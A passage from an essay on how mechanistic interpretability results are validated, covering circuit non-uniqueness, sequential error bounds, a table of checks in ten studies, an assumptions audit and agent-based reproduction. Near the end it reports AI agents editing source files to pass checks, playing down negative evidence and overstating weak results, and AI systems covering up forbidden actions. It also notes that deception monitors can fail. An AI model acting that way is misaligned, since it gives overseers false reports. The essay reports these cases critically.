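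More neurons made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions reduced the number, presumably because fewer neurons were spare. Language models perform many tasks, so the problem may be milder in them. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

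*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the reply that an explanation may be useful without being unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if each XOR algorithm correctly predicts the effects of its own interventions, someone who only wants to control the network can use either. This seems right for control, but it does not help someone who wants to identify the algorithm the network uses. Explanations of a language model that agree on every tested prompt may also disagree on others.

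### Error bounds that survive repeated checking

The tests described so far assume that the researcher decides in advance how much data to collect. In practice, people often check the score after 100 prompts, run more if it is disappointing, and stop once it looks good. If each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Repeated checks of a growing dataset share data, so the chance is lower than that, but it is still well above 5%.

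Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapted a statistical remedy to ablation and patching scores. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of prompts n fixed in advance, a simple 95% margin of error is:

margin = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for a single check is 4.3 percentage points. To check after every prompt, the researcher can divide the 5% chance of error among all possible checks, which raises the margin at 1,000 prompts to 9.5 points. The resulting range is called a confidence sequence and is valid at every sample size at once.

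A better version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the true average, the researcher starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on whether the next score will be higher or lower than that value. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out any value for which the money reaches $20. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this kind of evidence an e-value and notes that researchers can multiply e-values from independent studies, so a second team could add to the first team's evidence instead of starting again.

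Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads on the IOI task by restoring their original activations in a run on an altered prompt. After 2,000 prompts, the simple margin was about 7 points and the betting margin was about 0.5. For the 13-head set, 357 prompts were enough to establish that it recovers at least 95% of the behaviour on average.

Three Name Mover heads alone reached the same standard after 840 prompts, but this does not show that three heads can do the task, because their restored activations already include the effects of earlier heads. Capping the score at 100% also hides overshooting. Asiaee says that the method cannot establish whether a score measures the right thing.

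Researchers may also concentrate on the interventions that seem most likely to expose a failure. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 10% of the planned test, but the researcher performs it half the time. If each of those results gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, the weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the planned test's average. The researcher must choose each swap before seeing its result, but can base the choice on all earlier results.

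These guarantees cover one claim, fixed in advance. Changing the circuit after seeing where it fails creates a new claim, which needs fresh prompts or its own share of the permitted error. The same applies to picking the best of several circuits. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates. With 2,000 prompts fixed in advance, allowing for 20 candidate circuits widens the simple margin only from 3.0 points to 4.1.

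## Which validation practices were common and which were missing

Many of the tests described so far appeared after the best-known community studies. Simpler checks were available from the start. Researchers could remove a component, run it without the rest of the model, compare it with random alternatives, or repeat the test with another kind of ablation.

The table below records eight such checks for ten studies from 2022 to 2024. The selection favours well-known work, so the counts do not show how common each practice was across the field. Comparing a component with every alternative counts as a random control. Held-out prompts are inputs not used to form the claim. A study shows failures if its authors report results that their explanation does not cover. An outside re-test is one by a team that shares no authors with the original study. "Partly" means the check covers only some of the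 claim. A question mark means the answer is unsettled, so every total is a minimum.

| Study | Necessity test | Sufficiency test | Random control | Second ablation method | Held-out prompts | Spread across prompts | Failures shown | Outside re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
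| Greater-than | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly |
| Group composition | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Copy suppression | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Partly | Yes | ? |
| " an" neuron | Not reported | Partly | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Partly | Yes | ? |
| Gurnee and colleagues, sparse probing | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
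| Cunningham and colleagues, SAEs | Yes | Partly | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly |
| Marks and colleagues, feature circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |

All ten teams intervened on their models. Nine removed part of the model's computation and measured how much performance fell, while the " an" neuron team restored the neuron's activation. Seven ran a clear sufficiency test, and seven tested their claim on held-out prompts.

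All ten papers also reported results that their explanations did not cover. For example, 79 of the 512 neurons in the main modular addition model did not fit the formula well. Casper's complaint that researchers report only their successes therefore doesn't describe these papers well, although most of the teams chose a task or component that looked promising.

Five studies had a random control, and four of them examined neurons or features in language models. Studies of attention-head circuits had weaker controls. Wang and colleagues compared the Name Movers' copying with that of an average head, but they compared the full IOI circuit only with a smaller circuit that they had also picked by hand. The docstring team compared their circuit's accuracy with guessing, which may be much easier to beat than a random circuit.

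No study is confirmed to have fully tested its results with a second ablation method or fully reported how much they varied across prompts. Wang and colleagues came close on both. They tried zero ablation but called the results noisy and gave no figures. They reported standard deviations for heads' attention to each name, but only an average for the circuit's score. Two years later, Miller and colleagues found that this score rose above 100% under a different ablation method and varied widely between prompts. Either check, done fully, could have warned Wang and colleagues of these problems.

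Outside teams re-tested at least four of the studies and found something to revise in each. The IOI and docstring scores depended heavily on the choice of ablation. About half of the edges in a simplified greater-than circuit were unnecessary. The group composition networks had a structure that neither of the first two teams had fully described. Later researchers kept much of all four original studies, but the studies' own checks had not revealed these problems.

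### An audit of stated assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of whether authors who make causal claims state what must be true for those claims to follow from their experiments. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not switch on a route the model does not normally use.

Lin and Liu coded ten papers, only one of which, the IOI study, is in the table above. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partly. The other two kept the score and the assumptions separate, and were mainly about how interpretability methods can fail.

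A score measures how much the output changed after an intervention, and a larger change does not necessarily mean that the explanation is more accurate. Makelov and colleagues' patches, for example, had large effects through routes that the intact model did not seem to use.

Some of the audit's descriptions are wrong. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26. They place Anthropic's 2023 SAE features in GPT-2, although that study used a one-layer model. They also write that Huang and colleagues assumed single neurons were the right units to test, but that study swapped the activations of groups of neurons and found no task on which changing one neuron was enough.

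Two of the audit's judgements also seem unfair to the IOI study. Lin and Liu code it as having no test that could count against its assumptions, and write that it never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues used their completeness test to look for omitted pathways, and the Backup Name Movers they found are a parallel pathway. They did not list their assumptions in a separate section, but they tested at least two that Lin and Liu wanted them to state.

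An extension to 30 papers adds less evidence than its size suggests, because two people coded each paper from its title, abstract, year, venue and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 has a section on identification assumptions, but an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper has.

The coders also often disagreed. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26:

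kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 42% of papers. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, since coders would have easily recognised clear statements. That may be partly true, but abstracts rarely have room for assumptions, even when the paper states them clearly later.

Agreement on whether papers used a score in place of assumptions had a kappa of 0.43. Lin and Liu counted 19 of 30 papers that did this when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they did not. The 19 included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven papers on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching had made those authors more careful, but the numbers are too small to say much about this.

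The paper describes its ten-paper sample as purposive, meaning selected to support its argument, and says that its position does not depend on how common the problem is. This is reasonable because a causal claim needs assumptions however many papers omit them.

The audit and the table also show related gaps. A second ablation method tests the assumption that the result doesn't depend on the replacement value, and a random control tests the assumption that a circuit could not score well without the right mechanism. Researchers who had written these assumptions down would have had an obvious reason to test them.

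### Why researchers left checks out

Researchers sometimes skipped validation checks partly because they lacked time. Wang and colleagues say they omitted several checks of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads "due to time constraints". Many community projects began in programmes lasting weeks or months, or at weekend hackathons. Some tests were also impossible to run in full, such as checking completeness on every subset of the IOI circuit's heads.

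Effort is a poor explanation for why researchers so often skipped the rarest checks in the table, though. A researcher who has built a circuit and the code to test it can substitute another set of activations with little extra work. Reporting a standard deviation takes even less work, because the researcher already has the score for each prompt.

Researchers also lacked shared procedures. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of patching methods appeared in late 2023, and Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, Miller and colleagues' re-scoring and InterpBench came in 2024. Before then, each team had to invent its own standards, as the IOI team did with its faithfulness, completeness and minimality criteria.

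The lack of random controls is harder to excuse, because the problems with probes and Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on random directions had both shown the value of such controls before 2022. Wang and colleagues cited the Bolukbasi paper as a reason to worry about misleading explanations.

Incentives probably mattered more. A second ablation or a random baseline can make a circuit look worse, but rarely earns researchers credit. Redwood ran into this with causal scrubbing, which tended to give explanations low scores. Checking someone else's result is often even less rewarding. Lan and colleagues note that small replications, partial results and failed extensions often don't amount to a paper, so researchers leave them in forum posts, chat servers and private messages.

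There is also a reasonable case for loose standards in a young field. Lan and colleagues, who now want stricter auditing, say that mechanistic interpretability benefited from early flexibility because nobody yet knew what good experiments looked like. A checklist written in 2022 might have required zero ablation, which Rushing and Nanda later advised researchers to avoid. It might also have discouraged publication of the " an" neuron study, which reported a useful result after one weekend.

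The argument is much stronger for hypotheses than for results that others build on. Researchers used hand-found circuits as the correct answers when comparing automated search methods, so any error in those circuits could make a good method look bad or a bad one look good. By that stage, a few more checks on the original circuits would have been well worth the effort.

### Stating assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text would list the assumptions and the reasons for believing each one. Authors would test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if the assumption is false, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of the claim if the main assumptions are false.

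A list of the IOI study's assumptions would include that the circuit covers every route the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The last might have been the most useful to write down, because the paper defines the task as predicting "Mary" but scores the circuit only on how much higher its logit is for "Mary" than for "John".

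An exchange about SAEs shows how stating an assumption can lead to a test. In the comments on the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request for a giraffe into 50 numbers for properties such as furriness and tail length, and its second half uses those numbers to draw the animal. An SAE trained on the second half might find a "giraffe" feature because giraffes form a cluster in the data, even though that half works only with the 50 properties.

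Bushnaq had identified an assumption that many SAE researchers were making, that the features an SAE finds are variables the model uses. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the example was unlike a language model. A language model can do a vast number of tasks but does only a few at once, so a method that looks for sparse features suits it better.

Sam Marks pointed out that researchers could test part of the worry by training an SAE on a model with random weights, because any meaningful features would then have to come from the data. He and two colleagues had already done this with the MLP layers of Pythia-70M. Most of the resulting features activated on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the best ones responded to single tokens. When the team kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, the best features responded to small groups of related words,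 such as "make", "makes" and "making".

This is good evidence that SAEs on the trained model, which had much better features, were detecting something the model had learned. It does not fully answer Bushnaq's objection, because a trained network could preserve clusters in the data without using them as variables.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section could turn into boilerplate. An author could write that "the circuit is assumed complete" without elaborating. Requiring authors to name a finding that would count against each assumption makes this harder, but only if reviewers enforce it.

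### Continuous public review

Marks posted the random-weights experiment as a reply to a comment, where readers of Cunningham and colleagues' paper would be unlikely to find it. Heap and colleagues published their larger version more than a year later. Lan and colleagues want a public platform for such results that would work alongside peer review and stay open after publication.

A proposed platform would let users attach a replication, a criticism or a negative result to a claim, and others could comment on it or extend it. The most useful advice would develop into guidelines, which experts would check and anyone could propose changes to. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone found a fault in the IOI circuit, for example, readers could see which later studies had relied on it.

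Lan and colleagues' early guidelines say researchers should run their method on a random model or scrambled labels, report unfavourable cases, and test explanations on data unlike the data used to form them. For SAE features, they also recommend checking for cases that a feature misses because of absorption. These would be minimum requirements, so deciding whether a study is correct would still take judgement.

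The main difficulty is finding people to do the work. Lan and colleagues recognise that the platform needs active users and describe it as an extension of LessWrong, but LessWrong's annual review already struggles to attract reviewers. Better organisation would not by itself give researchers a reason to spend a week checking someone else's circuit, although it would make existing criticism easier to find.

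### Agents that rerun the code

AI agents could do some of that work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system on Anthropic's Claude Code that reads a project's report, code and data and then runs the experiments. A new agent tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and another checks whether it succeeded. The system also tests whether the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

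The team tried it on 30 interpretability projects. People had written ten of them, and an AI agent had produced the other 20, ten by attempting to reproduce known results and ten by investigating open questions. Human experts worked through the same checklists and identified 87 failures. The agents found 67 of these (77%), and another 51 that the experts had missed.

The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the experts on over 80% of judgements, compared with about 45% for versions that could only read the report or could read the code but not run it. In one project, the reported correlation was 0.66, but the agent got 0.72 because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. In a repository written by people, the code for two reported sets of experiments was missing.

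The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three hours for repositories written by people. The agents needed about one hour for those. A basic check therefore takes only a few hours even without agents, which again suggests that incentives have been a bigger obstacle than the time required.

Bai and colleagues report that over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This figure overstates the problem, because failing an item in any of three runs counted as a failure, and some failures were coding errors that the original agent had fixed in its next step. The experts were three of the paper's authors, with only one assigned to each project.

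The failures also do not count against the studies in the table. IOI, docstring completion, greater-than, copy suppression and modular addition were among the known results, but in each case the system evaluated an AI agent's new attempt, not the original code. In the IOI attempt, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. The most common inconsistency across the projects was a lack of error bars or other statistical information, similar to the gap in the table's column on spread.

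The agents need supervision too. In early runs, they sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts and access controls mostly stopped this. The agents also tended to play down negative evidence when the instructions were ambiguous.

Rerunning code is good for finding missing files, undisclosed choices and numbers that don't match, but it would not have caught the main problems with the IOI circuit. The doubts concern the choice of test, so an agent that correctly reran the original test should get about 87% again. An agent could help with those doubts if told to repeat the experiment with other ablations and random circuits, and could do so far more cheaply than a person.

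### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers have responded to these difficulties by judging interpretability mainly by what people can do with it. Wang and colleagues had already used their circuit to design sentences that would make GPT-2 fail, and presented this as a way to evaluate what they had learned.

The large companies have since made usefulness central to their research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven co-authors, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Four of the eight, Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Callum McDougall, had between them worked on five of the ten studies in the table. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the next day, Nanda described using proxy tasks, which are testable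 stand-ins for a safety problem in current models.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had long focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

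Lindsey gives several safety reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models.

A practical test avoids some of the arguments about scores. In Marks and colleagues' biography experiment, removing features made a classifier much more accurate, and readers can see that this is useful without deciding whether a score of 87% is high. A practical test can also compare a method with the best available alternative instead of a randomised model. This is often a demanding standard, since simple probes did better than SAE features at detecting known properties.

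Success on a task does not show that the explanation behind it is right. If most of the deceptive answers in a test are about money, a monitor that catches 95% of them may have learned to detect the topic, and could fail when a model lies about something else. Held-out prompts and random controls are as necessary here as they were for the French neuron.

Investigating an incident requires even more care, because a claim about why a model acted as it did is a causal claim about a single event. Investigators can't measure its accuracy over thousands of similar cases. They can change the supposed cause, rerun the model and see whether it still misbehaves, but the result depends on many of the same choices as a circuit score, including what they replace the cause with. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these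 tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
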